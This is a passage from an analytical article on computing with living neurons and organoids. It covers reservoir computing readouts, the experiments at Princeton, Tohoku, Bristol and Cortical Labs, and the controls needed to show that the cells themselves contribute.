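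It has a stronger case against the word "sentience", which appeared in the DishBrain paper's title. The paper defined the word narrowly, roughly as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Most readers would take it to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment didn't test. A later review, *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "synthetic biological intelligence" and describes the core function of neural tissue as processing information and responding accordingly. An experiment can measure those abilities, although to most people "intelligence" also suggests more than a slight improvement at hitting a simulated ball.

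The post is less convincing when it calls DishBrain the first experiment to close the loop between response and stimulation in a dish. Shahaf and Marom had already made the stimulus depend on the response in 2001, and Kagan and colleagues cite several other earlier experiments. They also say few publications have reported rigorous real-time systems of this kind.

### Three linked organoids

A 2026 study in *Communications Biology* suggests that a network's layout affects whether stimulation can improve it. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes how Yoshiho Ikeuchi of the University of Tokyo and his colleagues placed one, two or three human brain organoids on chips covered with electrodes. The organoids had more than two weeks to grow connecting fibers, and those sharing a chip began to fire in sync.

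For the next two weeks, the team stimulated two sites on each chip 100 times a day. A machine-learning program then used the neurons' activity to predict which site had received the pulse. At first it was right about half the time, because the researchers had chosen sites whose responses were hard to tell apart.

In the networks of three organoids, the responses gradually became easier to distinguish, and they also became faster and more stable. Single organoids and pairs did not improve, and neither did networks of three that did not receive the daily stimulation.

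Those comparisons matter because of how the team chose the sites. If researchers pick pairs of responses that look unusually similar on one day, some will look less similar later because the first measurement was partly due to chance. That would have happened in the unstimulated networks too, so chance alone can't easily explain why the stimulated ones improved.

It's less clear that the number of organoids made the difference. On the chips with one or two organoids, both stimulation sites were on the same organoid. On the chips with three, the sites were on different organoids, and the researchers recorded from the third. The improvement might depend on keeping the two inputs apart, which could be tested in part by placing both inputs on one organoid in a network of three. Either explanation would be useful to the designers of 3D-MIND, who have built one continuous network.

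### How to test a claim of learning

*Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks* loosely defines learning as changing behavior to become more successful at a task chosen in advance. By that definition, a culture whose connections have changed has learned only if the stimulation made it better at the task.

An unstimulated control shows how much a culture changes by itself. The control should be the same age and have the same fluid changes, since either could affect its activity. Experiments with feedback also need a control that receives pulses unrelated to its responses. Shahaf and Marom ran their procedure without feedback and found no decline in the number of pulses needed, good evidence that the feedback mattered.

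The baseline has to be stable, or at least long enough to show how fast the culture is drifting. The 2006 experiments showed that a single recording before stimulation can't measure drift. 3D-MIND should be well suited to this because it can record from the same culture for months.

Reversing the change is a stricter test. If one order of pulses strengthens a connection and the opposite order then weakens it, drift is an unlikely explanation. Kumar and colleagues achieved this reversal in exploratory tests. A response that falls and then recovers after a rest doesn't show that a connection changed, because neurons can tire. When Wagenaar and colleagues stimulated an electrode once a second for an hour, the responses fell, then recovered after the pulses slowed to one a minute.

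The change also has to last. Wagenaar and colleagues required a change to last about an hour, and some of the changes that Kumar and colleagues made lasted at least 90 minutes. A practical computer would need changes to last far longer, because a program trained to read a network may make mistakes when the connections shift. The Princeton team stimulated and recorded its network over several months, but it isn't clear from the public accounts how long any individual change lasted, or whether the team compared stimulated cultures with unstimulated ones.

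## Reading patterns out of the network

Training an artificial neural network means setting its connections to suitable values, which engineers can't do with living synapses. Reservoir computing avoids this problem because engineers need to train only the readout, a program that interprets the activity of the network (the reservoir). Researchers developed the method in the early 2000s with simulated networks, where it also saves a lot of computation.

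Many physical systems with complicated responses can serve as reservoirs. *Biological neurons act as generalization filters in reservoir computing* (Sumi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2022) mentions optical circuits, soft materials and even water in a bucket. So a culture that works as a reservoir isn't necessarily doing anything a brain does.

Reservoir computing doesn't require the long-term stimulation that the Princeton team used to tune its network, but the two can be combined because engineers can train the readout after the tuning.

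### From pulses to an answer

After a pattern of pulses reaches the culture, a program counts the spikes at each electrode over some period, perhaps the next 100 milliseconds. With 50 electrodes, this gives a list of 50 numbers, written x. Dividing the same period into ten bins would give 500 numbers and keep some information about timing. The readout then calculates

y = Wx + b

where W is a set of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The program multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results. One output is enough to choose between two patterns, with a positive y meaning pattern A and a negative y meaning pattern B. For more patterns, W has a row of weights for each one, and the program picks the pattern with the largest output.

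Researchers find the weights from examples. They send each pattern many times, record the responses, and look for weights that bring y close to the correct answers. A common method is ridge regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is

W = Ŷ Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where X is a table with one column of spike counts for each training trial, and Ŷ is a matching table of correct answers. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the inverse of a matrix. The number λ controls how heavily the method penalizes large weights. To fit b at the same time, the program adds an extra 1 to every column of X, and the weight on that entry becomes b.

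In a hypothetical example, a culture has two electrodes and b is zero. Pattern A produces 6 spikes at the first electrode and 2 at the second, while pattern B produces 3 and 5. The correct answers are 1 for A and −1 for B. With no penalty, weights of 0.29 and −0.38 give those answers. With λ = 1, the value Sumi and colleagues used, the weights shrink to 0.26 and −0.34, and the outputs become 0.90 and −0.89. A new trial with 5 spikes at the first electrode and 3 at the second would give 0.30, so the program would choose A.

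The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the readout less sensitive to chance patterns in the training data. With 50 electrodes and only 20 training trials, a program without a penalty can almost always find weights that give 20 correct answers, even if the spike counts are pure noise, but those weights would fail on new trials.

The public accounts don't identify the algorithm that Princeton trained. If it was more powerful than a linear readout, it could have done some of the processing that reservoir computing normally leaves to the network.

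### What a network can add

A linear readout can't perform some very simple tasks on raw inputs. The classic example is exclusive-or, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on. Let u₁ be 1 if electrode 1 delivers a pulse and 0 if it doesn't, and let u₂ be the same for electrode 2. A linear readout of the pulses themselves would be

y = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + b

The outputs for no pulses and for both pulses add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the outputs for a pulse at electrode 1 alone and a pulse at electrode 2 alone. Exclusive-or requires both single-pulse outputs to be above some threshold and the other two outputs to be below it, which would make the two totals different. Since the totals are always equal, no choice of weights can produce exclusive-or.

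Suppose the network contains a neuron that reaches its threshold only when signals arrive from both electrodes. Let z be 1 when that neuron fires and 0 when it doesn't. The readout y = u₁ + u₂ − 2z gives the right answer every time.

| Pulse at electrode 1 (u₁) | Pulse at electrode 2 (u₂) | Neuron fires (z) | Output (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

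A neuron that detects pairs imperfectly also works, as long as its response to both pulses differs from the sum of its responses to each pulse alone. For example, if it fired twice after either pulse alone and three times after both, the readout could be y = 2s − 3u₁ − 3u₂, where s is its number of spikes. Neurons often meet this condition because they have thresholds and a limit to how fast they can fire.

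The public accounts of 3D-MIND don't mention an exclusive-or test. An easier task might not need the neurons to combine their inputs. For instance, a linear readout of the raw pulses could distinguish pulses at electrodes 1 and 2 from pulses at electrodes 3 and 4.

### What makes a useful reservoir

To recognize patterns, a network has to respond differently to different inputs. Sumi and colleagues tested this in flat cultures of neurons from the rat cortex, which they confined to four connected squares, each 200 micrometers wide. They made the neurons sensitive to light, lit one of three places for 100 milliseconds, and filmed 60 neurons in each network using a dye that brightens when a cell is active. The distance between two responses, averaged over time, was 1.1 when the inputs differed and 0.98 when they were the same.

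Those distances differ by only about 12%, yet a linear readout identified the place correctly 75% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the labels, it was right 32% of the time, about as often as guessing among three places. The readout can do well despite the small difference because training can give small weights to neurons whose activity varies for unrelated reasons, whereas the distance counts every neuron equally.

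A reservoir must also respond similarly when the same input returns. A related requirement is the echo state property, which means that after enough time, the network's activity depends on the inputs it has received and no longer on its starting state. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* credits Kubota and colleagues with identifying this property in cultured networks. A culture that bursts spontaneously probably has it only approximately, because just after a burst many neurons are temporarily less able to fire in response to a pulse.

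To recognize a sequence, the network also needs fading memory, which means its activity carries traces of recent inputs for a while and then loses them, so that old inputs don't interfere with new ones. Sumi and colleagues tested this by training a readout to reproduce a flash of light after a delay. They scored the readout by the squared correlation between its output and the delayed flash, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match.

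The average score stayed above 0.1, a fairly low bar, for delays of up to 1.2 seconds. The memory lasted about a second according to the 2022 preprint, but several hundred milliseconds according to the version published in 2023. The dye takes time to fade after a neuron fires, so some of the memory may have been in the dye rather than the network. Electrodes like those in 3D-MIND avoid this problem because they detect spikes directly.

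Networks with longer memory can respond less consistently. In *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs*, Milisav, Luppi and colleagues (2026) varied the overall strength of the connections in simulated networks of 400 units. Activity dies away quickly when connections are weak. Connections that are too strong can make a network chaotic, so that tiny differences grow and repeated inputs produce diverging responses. Memory was best near the boundary between fading and chaotic activity.

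### Princeton's two tests

The spatial test mainly requires different inputs to produce different responses, which may not depend on synapses. A pulse makes nearby neurons fire directly, so a readout might succeed just by learning which electrodes detect spikes near the stimulation. Excluding those electrodes, or the first few milliseconds of the response, would make the test harder.

Patterns that used the same electrodes in different combinations would be harder still to tell apart. Suppose the correct answer were "A" for pulses at electrodes 1 and 3 or at 2 and 4, and "B" for pulses at 1 and 4 or at 2 and 3. Each electrode would appear equally often under both answers, so only the combination would distinguish them. This is a version of exclusive-or. The pairs of patterns that Princeton University mentions could have been easy or hard to tell apart.

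*Recent Advances in Physical Reservoir Computing* (2018) describes a 2007 experiment by Hafizovic and colleagues in which a flat culture of rat cortical neurons responded differently to two patterns of voltage pulses.

The temporal test could show more about the network. If both patterns use the same electrodes and the same number of pulses, a readout can distinguish them only by some effect of timing. How much memory this takes depends on when the program counts the spikes.

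In an invented example, two pulses arrive either 20 or 100 milliseconds apart. If the program divides the whole recording into 10-millisecond bins, the direct response to the second pulse falls into a different bin in each pattern, so the readout can identify the pattern even if the neurons have no memory. If the program counts spikes only after the second pulse, the readout can identify the pattern only if the counts depend on how long ago the first pulse arrived.

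Suppose the effect of a pulse decays exponentially with a time constant of 50 milliseconds. About 67% of the first pulse's effect would remain after 20 milliseconds and 14% after 100, so the network would be in clearly different states when a second pulse arrived after those two gaps. With gaps of one and two seconds, almost nothing would remain, and the patterns would look the same. The memory of the first pulse could come from activity circulating through the network or from individual cells being harder to excite just after firing.

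The public accounts don't give the time between Princeton's pulses or the period over which the program read the response. Without those details, success on the temporal test is good evidence that the recordings preserved timing, but weaker evidence that the network retained information about earlier pulses.

### Spoken digits

Sumi and colleagues also gave their cultures more natural temporal patterns, recordings of people saying "zero" and "one". They split each recording into 17 frequency bands and assigned each band to one neuron. They shone a larger spot of light on a neuron when its band was louder.

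For a single speaker, the readout identified the digit correctly 82.5% of the time on average. Accuracy for individual networks ranged from 17% to 100%. Each network had only six test trials, so the lowest score was one correct answer out of six.

The better networks tended to be more modular, meaning activity was more closely correlated within groups of neurons than between them. Five of the six most modular networks scored 100%. In the least modular ones, the activity of nearly all the neurons rose and fell together, so recording 60 of them gave little more information than recording one.

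The researchers then trained the readout on a woman's voice and tested it on a man's, or the reverse. A readout that used the light patterns directly, without the neurons, fell to chance accuracy (50%). With the neurons in between, accuracy was 64%, which is why they call the neurons "generalization filters".

The neurons seem to have helped by blurring the input. The distance between different classes was about nine times the distance between repeats of the same class in the light patterns, but only 1.2 times in the neurons' responses. The blurring probably made it harder to recognize a familiar speaker's digits, but it also removed some of the differences between speakers. Sumi and colleagues suggest that the noise in living neurons works like the random variation that engineers add to training data to help a program generalize. Researchers could test this by adding artificial noise to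 the light patterns and seeing whether a readout without neurons then recognizes a new speaker's digits equally well.

### Generating waveforms

A reservoir can also generate its own signal if its output returns to it as input. Yuki Sono, Hideaki Yamamoto and colleagues at Tohoku University and Future University Hakodate published an experiment of this kind in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 12 March 2026. Several of them had worked on the spoken-digit study. Tohoku University announced the experiment in *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations* (2026).

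Tom's Hardware's *Researchers train living rat neurons to perform real-time AI computations* gives most of the publicly reported details. The team grew rat cortical neurons in 128 square wells, each about 100 micrometers wide and holding 14.6 neurons on average, for a total of almost 1,900. Tiny channels linked the wells, either in a regular lattice or in a sparser layout with groups nested inside larger groups. An array of 26,400 electrodes, spaced 17.5 micrometers apart, sat underneath.

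A program smoothed the recorded spikes into continuous signals, multiplied each by a weight and added them up. It then sent the result back to the neurons as electrical stimulation. Each loop took about 333 milliseconds. The researchers trained only the readout, not the feedback connections.

They adjusted the readout with an algorithm called FORCE, which David Sussillo and Larry Abbott introduced in 2009. At every step it calculates

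e = w · x − f

new w = w − e · P · x

where w is the list of weights, x the current activity, f the value the output should have, and e the error. P is a matrix that the program updates as it goes, and it has the same role as the inverse matrix in ridge regression. Ridge regression normally fits all the weights at once from a finished recording, but here the weights affect the stimulation and therefore the next recording, so the program has to adjust them while the loop is running.

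The system learned to produce triangle waves, square waves and sine waves with periods of 4, 10 and 30 seconds. It also approximated the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic three-dimensional path from a simplified model of convection. The correlation between the output and the target was above 0.8 in all three dimensions.

That last result comes from the learning phase, when the algorithm had the correct value and could adjust the weights about three times a second. A slowly changing output could match its target just because the algorithm kept correcting it. A better test is to freeze the weights and let the loop run by itself. When the researchers did this, the error increased in 99% of trials, according to Tom's Hardware. The university's announcement mentions "stably reproducing" sine waves, and one of its captions says the network keeps generating trained signals "under suitable conditions".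 Both accounts could be true, because the 99% figure doesn't show how large the increases were.

The delay in the loop also limits which waves the system can produce. At three updates a second, a 4-second sine wave gets only 12 updates per cycle, and the system can't represent anything faster than 1.5 cycles per second. *Theory of temporal pattern learning in echo state networks* (Hakim and Karma, 2026) shows that an artificial reservoir with weak feedback learns a pattern roughly by building it out of sine waves. A square wave needs many fast sine waves to make its sharp corners, but only three of the sine waves in a 4-second square wave are slow enough for the system to represent. This helps explain why the Tohoku system had trouble with sharp edges.

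The advance in the 2026 experiment was probably the variety of waveforms. *Recent Advances in Physical Reservoir Computing* describes a 2016 experiment in which FORCE held the output of a culture at a constant value, and Sumi and colleagues cite a 2021 study that used FORCE for motor control. These earlier studies make it doubtful that the 2026 experiment was the first successful use of FORCE to generate time-series data with living neurons, as Neuroscience News' *Wetware AI* (2026) claims.

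The comparison with ordinary cultures is more relevant to 3D-MIND. When the Tohoku team let neurons grow without wells, the networks failed to learn any of the targets. The average correlation between pairs of neurons was 0.45 in those networks, compared with 0.11 in the lattice and 0.12 in the nested layout. A rough calculation shows why this makes such a difference. If N signals all have the same correlation ρ with one another, a standard measure of how many independent signals they amount to is

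N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ²)

For 1,000 signals, for example, this gives about 5 independent signals when ρ is 0.45 and about 76 when ρ is 0.11. A readout can build complicated waveforms much more easily from 76 than from 5.

As far as public accounts show, 3D-MIND has no separate wells, so it could have the same problem. But five independent signals may be enough to tell two patterns apart, so success in Princeton's tests doesn't mean the network could handle a task like Tohoku's.

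### What simulations suggest about wiring

Simulations let researchers change a network's layout while keeping everything else the same, which is very hard to do with living cells. In *Reservoir computing in simulated neuronal cultures*, Mats Houben, Haeb and colleagues (2026) used a model of how cultures grow and fire to compare uniform networks with modular ones. The modular networks had longer fading memory, tolerated more noise, and were less affected by changes in their connections. All three properties would be useful in a device meant to last for months.

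Putting modules inside larger modules may help further. Milisav and colleagues simulated networks of 400 units in eight groups of 50, which the researchers could join into four larger groups and then into two. Each added level improved memory. Memory got worse when they rewired the networks to remove loops, probably because a signal lasts longer if it can circulate.

With Tohoku's living neurons, by contrast, the lattice outperformed the nested layout on every waveform. Milisav and colleagues kept the number of connections the same at each level, but Tohoku's nested layout had fewer connections between wells than its lattice. The lattice's neurons fired more as a result, which probably gave the readout more signal to use. The living experiment therefore doesn't show that nesting itself is harmful.

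Barros (2026), in *From communication to computation in neurons-on-a-chip*, compared nine layouts of 15 simulated neurons each. One task was to distinguish pulses arriving 8.5, 10, 11.5 and 13 times per second. Another was to tell whether site A or site B was stimulated first. Simple chains, in which each neuron passes signals almost entirely in one direction, did best at both, even though only about a third of their neurons responded reliably. Networks with more connections and more widespread activity generally did worse.

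Including neurons beyond the directly stimulated ones didn't improve the readout in any layout. The first neuron in a chain receives no signals from the others, so its response depends only on the stimulus and random noise. Chains may have done well because the rest of the network didn't disturb that response, rather than because they transformed the input usefully. Their performance therefore may not count against rich, recurrent networks like the one in 3D-MIND.

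None of the nine layouts showed much memory of inputs from 25 to 200 milliseconds earlier, although living cultures can retain information for that long. Fifteen neurons with fixed synapses may be too few. The simulation is more useful as a warning that a network can score well on a timing task when the stimulated cells already contain the answer.

Engineers often tune an artificial reservoir by scaling its spectral radius, a number calculated from the strengths of all its connections, but this approach may not carry over to living reservoirs. Mats Houben and colleagues looked at related properties of their simulated cultures and found no relationship with performance. That is fairly good news for the Princeton team, since nobody could measure every connection strength in a culture of 70,000 neurons.

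### When the reservoir changes

Unlike an artificial reservoir, a living one changes even when no one sets out to change it. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* points out that repeated inputs can reorganize a culture even when the researchers train only the readout, and that this reorganization can improve performance.

*Biomimetic Visual Information Spatiotemporal Encoding Method for In Vitro Biological Neural Networks* describes turning images into patterns of pulses and using a linear method to classify the networks' responses into ten groups. Accuracy rose from 71% to 80% over three rounds of stimulation, but the first figure had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the improvement may be partly chance.

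Changes can just as easily make a trained readout useless. *Computing with Living Neurons* (2026), from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, describes an attempt to prevent this with weak, regular flashes of light, meant to steady the culture's activity without suppressing its natural variety. Across hundreds of samples, the flashes improved both the readout's accuracy and its useful life by about 300% compared with the standard method. If accuracy means the share of correct answers, a 300% improvement quadruples it, so the standard method was right at most about a quarter of the time. The large gain may therefore be due as much to the culture's poor performance without the flashes as to their effectiveness.

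The Illinois team also moved a trained readout from one culture to another with similar activity patterns, which cut training time to minutes. This could be very useful for practical devices, because otherwise every new culture would need a readout trained from scratch. The transfer requires two cultures that behave alike, and 3D-MIND's cultures would also need their electrodes in equivalent positions. It isn't clear from the public accounts how long Princeton's readout worked before it needed retraining, or whether the team tried it on a second culture.

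## Testing whether the neurons do the work

A simple program can tell any two different patterns of pulses apart without any neurons. Write each pattern as a list with one number per electrode, and call the two lists u_A and u_B. For an incoming pattern u, the linear readout

y = (u_A − u_B) · (u − (u_A + u_B)/2)

is positive when u is pattern A and negative by the same amount when u is pattern B. Suppose A consists of pulses at electrodes 1 and 2, and B of pulses at electrodes 3 and 4. The formula then amounts to adding the pulses at 1 and 2 and subtracting those at 3 and 4, which gives 2 for A and −2 for B.

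Princeton University describes 3D-MIND's spatial test as using pairs of patterns. If each answer stood for a single pattern, a readout of the input pulses would have been right every time, and the culture could at best have matched it. A culture can only lose or rearrange information about which pattern arrived, and rearranging it helps only on tasks where a linear readout of the pulses does badly, such as exclusive-or.

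### Ruling out other explanations

The field has no standard way to check how much the neurons contribute. Schottlender and colleagues list the lack of well-defined benchmarking methods as one of the field's basic limitations. Readers therefore have to look at which controls each experiment included.

The easiest control is to train the same kind of readout on the raw pulses, with the same number of examples. If it scores as well as the readout of the neurons, the culture added nothing useful to that task. In the spoken-digit experiment by Sumi and colleagues, the readout of the neurons scored higher, but only when the speaker was new.

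The readout could also pick up the stimulation instead of the neurons' response. Pulses cause electrical disturbances in the recording, called stimulation artifacts. Different patterns leave different artifacts, so a program could identify the pattern from these alone. Researchers can discard the first few milliseconds of the recording after each pulse, or estimate the artifact's shape and subtract it.

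Silencing the neurons with tetrodotoxin tests this more directly, because the score should then drop to chance. A drug that blocks synapses but still lets neurons fire tests only whether the connections between neurons matter. If the score stays high with that drug, the readout probably relies on cells that the pulses excite directly, with little contribution from the connections.

Other controls check the scoring. A readout can memorize its training examples, so researchers have to test it on trials they held back. They can also shuffle the labels, randomly reassigning the correct answers, and train the readout again. A readout trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. If it does better, something is wrong with the procedure.

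Neither check detects a badly chosen order of trials. Suppose a team sends pattern A 100 times and then pattern B 100 times, while the culture's firing rate slowly rises. A readout could separate the two sets by firing rate, even if the pulses had no effect. It would succeed on held-out trials drawn from both sets, and its accuracy would fall to 50% with shuffled labels, as in a sound experiment. Sending the patterns in random order avoids the problem.

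Testing on later days shows whether the result lasts. In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing* (2026), a flat culture's responses still carried information about the stimulus, well above the simulated chance level, although the culture's state shifted from day to day. If researchers retrain the readout each day, success means that the patterns still produce different responses. Success with the old weights means that the responses have also stayed much the same. Repeating the test on other cultures shows whether the first one was exceptional.

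The most demanding comparison is with a simulated reservoir of equal size that receives the same pulses and whose readout gets the same training examples. For 3D-MIND, "equal size" should probably mean the same few dozen outputs instead of 70,000 simulated neurons, because the readout uses only the recorded activity. If the simulation does as well, the living network may still be computing, but almost any complicated network could do the same, and an ordinary laptop could run the simulation.

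### When the readout supplies the memory

In the earlier example with two pulses either 20 or 100 milliseconds apart, a readout that used the whole recording could tell the patterns apart even if the neurons had no memory. To test for memory, the readout has to use only the response to the last pulse, and both patterns have to end the same way. For example, a team could stimulate three electrodes in the order 1-2-3 or 2-1-3, with the same gaps between pulses. A network without memory would respond to the final pulse the same way both times, apart from noise. The final pulse would also leave much the same artifact in both recordings.

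### How many correct answers are enough?

Suppose a readout gets 15 out of 20 trials right when choosing between two equally common patterns. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of right and wrong answers, all equally likely if the readout is guessing. The number with at least 15 right is

15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700

where the terms count the sequences with exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. Guessing would therefore do this well about 2.1% of the time. It would get at least 14 right 5.8% of the time, so 15 is the lowest score that passes the usual 5% threshold.

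Passing the threshold gives little information about how accurate the readout is. With 15 right out of 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 51% to 91%. The threshold is also valid only if the team made a single attempt. If the team tried 20 ways of presenting the patterns and every readout performed at chance, there would be a 34% probability that at least one scored 15 or better.

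More trials narrow the interval, but only for the culture that produced them. If that culture happened to have good connections near its electrodes, all of its trials benefit from the same luck. For k cultures with m trials each, a common estimate of the equivalent number of independent trials is

k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials on the same culture. Take ρ as 0.1 for illustration. Then 200 trials on one culture are worth only about 10 independent trials as evidence about the method, while 10 trials on each of 20 cultures are worth about 105.

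An experiment at Dresden University of Technology shows how large the difference can be. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used a single culture of human neurons to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They shrank each image to 16 pixels, one for each stimulating electrode. Accuracy in the best session was 95.6% over 1,000 images. That number of images would by itself give a margin of error of only about 1.3 percentage points.

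But that was the best of 55 sessions with the same general method. Sessions that used electrodes with drifting signals reached only 83.3%, and accuracy with four digits instead of two was 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. In later experiments the culture's activity became concentrated in one area, and accuracy fell even after the team optimized the setup. The Dresden researchers warn that their results describe one culture, not cultures in general. They don't report the accuracy of a readout of the 16 pixels alone, which would probably do very well, since a zero is usually empty in the middle and a one isn't.

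### Which controls Princeton has reported

The public accounts of 3D-MIND don't mention any of these controls in connection with the recognition tests.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Public accounts of 3D-MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of the raw pulses | The patterns were easy to separate without neurons | Not stated |
| Removal of artifacts | The readout used electrical disturbances | Not stated |
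| Silenced network | The signal came from the electronics | Not stated; the abstract mentions drug responses, but not for this purpose |
| Shuffled labels | The scoring procedure was faulty | Not stated |
| Held-out trials | The readout memorized its examples | Not stated |
| Later days | The responses soon changed | Not stated; the team followed the network for over six months |
| Other cultures | One culture was exceptional | Not stated |
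| Simulated reservoir | Almost any complicated network would do | Not stated |
| Reading only after the last pulse | The readout supplied the memory | Not stated |

Announcements and abstracts seldom list controls, so their omission there isn't evidence that the team skipped them. Held-out trials in particular are so basic to machine learning that it would be surprising if the team hadn't used them.

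In Princeton's defense, the first paper on a device is usually meant to show that the device works, and the difficult part here was building a stable interface with living neurons at several depths. Two easy patterns are a reasonable test of whether signals can get into the tissue and usable signals can come out. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that a program could have identified the pulses directly. Princeton also hopes that larger versions will handle more complex tasks.

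This reply is a better reason for omitting the comparison with a simulated reservoir than it would be for omitting a test with silenced neurons, because even an interface paper has to show that the signals passed through cells. The reply also applies only to the modest claim. Princeton's announcement describes a device that "can be programmed to recognize patterns", and a reader who takes this to mean that the network does the recognizing also needs the comparison with the raw pulses.

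### Organoids that read Braille

One recent experiment did include that comparison. For *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, published in October 2026, researchers at the University of Bristol slid a touch sensor across the 26 Braille letters at five depths, ten times each, to make 1,300 recordings. A program divided each recording into eight regions and used the activity in each region to set the number, strength, length and timing of pulses at one of eight electrodes under an organoid. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then identified the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode over the next half second.

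Random guessing would be right 3.85% of the time. Single organoids gave accuracies from 57% to 67%, and the combined responses of three gave 83%. When the team applied the same classifier directly to the pulses, without an organoid, it was right 82% of the time. The difference of one percentage point is 13 letters out of 1,300.

The three organoids together preserved the information in the pulses, while each one alone lost much of it. That is a respectable result for living tissue with so few electrodes, but conventional software did most of what people would call recognizing the letters. It chose which features of the touch to send and learned which responses went with which letter.

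The Bristol team argues that the organoids also made the system more robust. When the researchers corrupted half of the channels in four ways, accuracy was 68% to 83% with the three organoids, compared with 55% to 67% with the pulses alone. However, they corrupted the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the organoids never received noisy input. The classifier also had responses from three organoids to use when some were corrupted, but only one copy of the pulses. A fairer test would corrupt the pulses before they reached the organoids, then give the classifier those corrupted pulses for comparison.

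Artifacts may also have affected the spike counts. The team discarded the first 10 milliseconds of each recording to avoid them. But each stimulus was a train of four to ten pulses spaced 10 milliseconds apart, so most of the pulses came after the discarded part. Unless the equipment removed the later artifacts another way, the program may have counted some of them as spikes. Much of the activity was probably real, since responses to a single pulse could last tens of milliseconds. Repeating the test with silenced organoids would show whether artifacts affected the counts.

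It isn't clear why three organoids did better than one. In *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough* (Ferreira, 2026), Tianyi Liu, who led the study, suggests that organoids respond to the same pulses in similar but not identical ways. Another possibility is that three noisy measurements are better than one. The team could test this by sending each letter to one organoid three times and combining the responses.

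### Neurons that play Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of about 200,000 human neurons controlling the main character in the 1993 shooting game Doom. Hashemi (2026) writes in *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* that the cells could play, but "not very well". According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the character wandered the corridors, fired its weapons and often died. The closest thing to a primary paper is Cole's *doom-neuron*, the documentation for the project's code, which describes the method but gives no scores.

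An encoder program takes in the game's screen and the distances to the walls, then chooses which electrodes to use to stimulate the neurons and how. A decoder program calculates the character's next action from the neurons' spikes. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts programs to earn more reward, trains the encoder and normally the decoder too. R&D World points out that the encoder, the learning algorithm and the reward system all run on ordinary silicon.

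Either program could therefore end up playing the game. Cole warns that the decoder tends to take over, but this warning is about an optional, more powerful decoder, not the linear one in the video. Cole's code can test for this by replacing the spikes with random numbers or zeros. Cole reports that the system learns nothing in either case and concludes that the neurons are doing the learning.

Replacing the spike counts with zeros or random numbers shows that the decoder needs a meaningful signal, but the encoder could be providing that signal. The linear decoder multiplies the spike counts by weights and adds no constant, so when every count is zero, every output is zero whatever the weights. The system then can't learn, with or without living neurons. Random numbers contain no information about the game, so they can't guide a useful response either. If the encoder computed the right action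 and stimulated whichever electrodes led to it, the neurons would only relay its output.

Cole also froze the encoder and still saw the rewards improve. This is better evidence, but the decoder keeps learning by default, and Cole doesn't mention freezing it too. With both programs frozen, any reliable improvement would have to come from the neurons. Another useful test would be to replace the neurons with a fixed simulated network. Scientific American reports that the system with neurons outperformed the learning algorithm alone, but gives no figures and doesn't explain what took the neurons' place.

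In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (2026), the journalist Buntz describes running Cole's code without living neurons. On the main computer, 27% of episodes passed a chosen reward threshold when the signal was intact, compared with 7% when it was random and 8% when it was zero. The character killed nothing in any of these episodes. Buntz takes the gap as a sign that the decoder isn't simply ignoring its input, but accepts that a test without neurons can't show that neurons learn.

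The gap appeared when there were no neurons, so a similar gap in the original demonstration on the real chip wouldn't prove that neurons had contributed. The evidence for the gap is also weaker than 451 independent episodes would provide, because the episodes on that computer came from 15 random starting points. Some of these led to rapid improvement and others to none, so the episodes were no more independent than repeated trials on one culture.

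### A robot dog and a simulated grid

Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* that Cortical Labs has also used neurons to steer a robot dog toward a target on a simple map. Nield gives no success rate or comparison with a robot without neurons. Brett Kagan, the company's chief executive, calls the work "a simple demonstration" and says that robots already control their bodies well but struggle to decide where and when to act. His remarks suggest that conventional software moved the legs while the neurons influenced the direction.

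The closest published research is the simulated navigation experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which used a six-by-six grid and no robot. A sensor indicated whether the odor was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The program converted this reading into a pulse rate and sent pulses at that rate to electrodes in the middle of the chip. Three outer groups of electrodes stood for turning left, moving forward and turning right. The group whose activity rose most above its usual level determined the move. As in DishBrain, predictable pulses followed good moves and random pulses followed bad ones.

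Unlike the Doom system, this one kept its encoder and decoder fixed during each trial, so the software couldn't learn the task. Over five episodes, Zhou and colleagues measured how often the move matched the sensor. Random guessing would match a third of the time.

| Condition | Match in episode 1 | Match in episode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% of settings | 35% | 42% |
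| Best 1%, with the three moves reassigned | 32% | 29% |
| Fluid without cells | 7% | 9% |

The test without cells shows that the electronics alone couldn't produce the result. Its scores were far below chance, perhaps because the program kept choosing the same move when there were no spikes. Chance, which is one third, is therefore a fairer benchmark for the neurons than the scores without cells.

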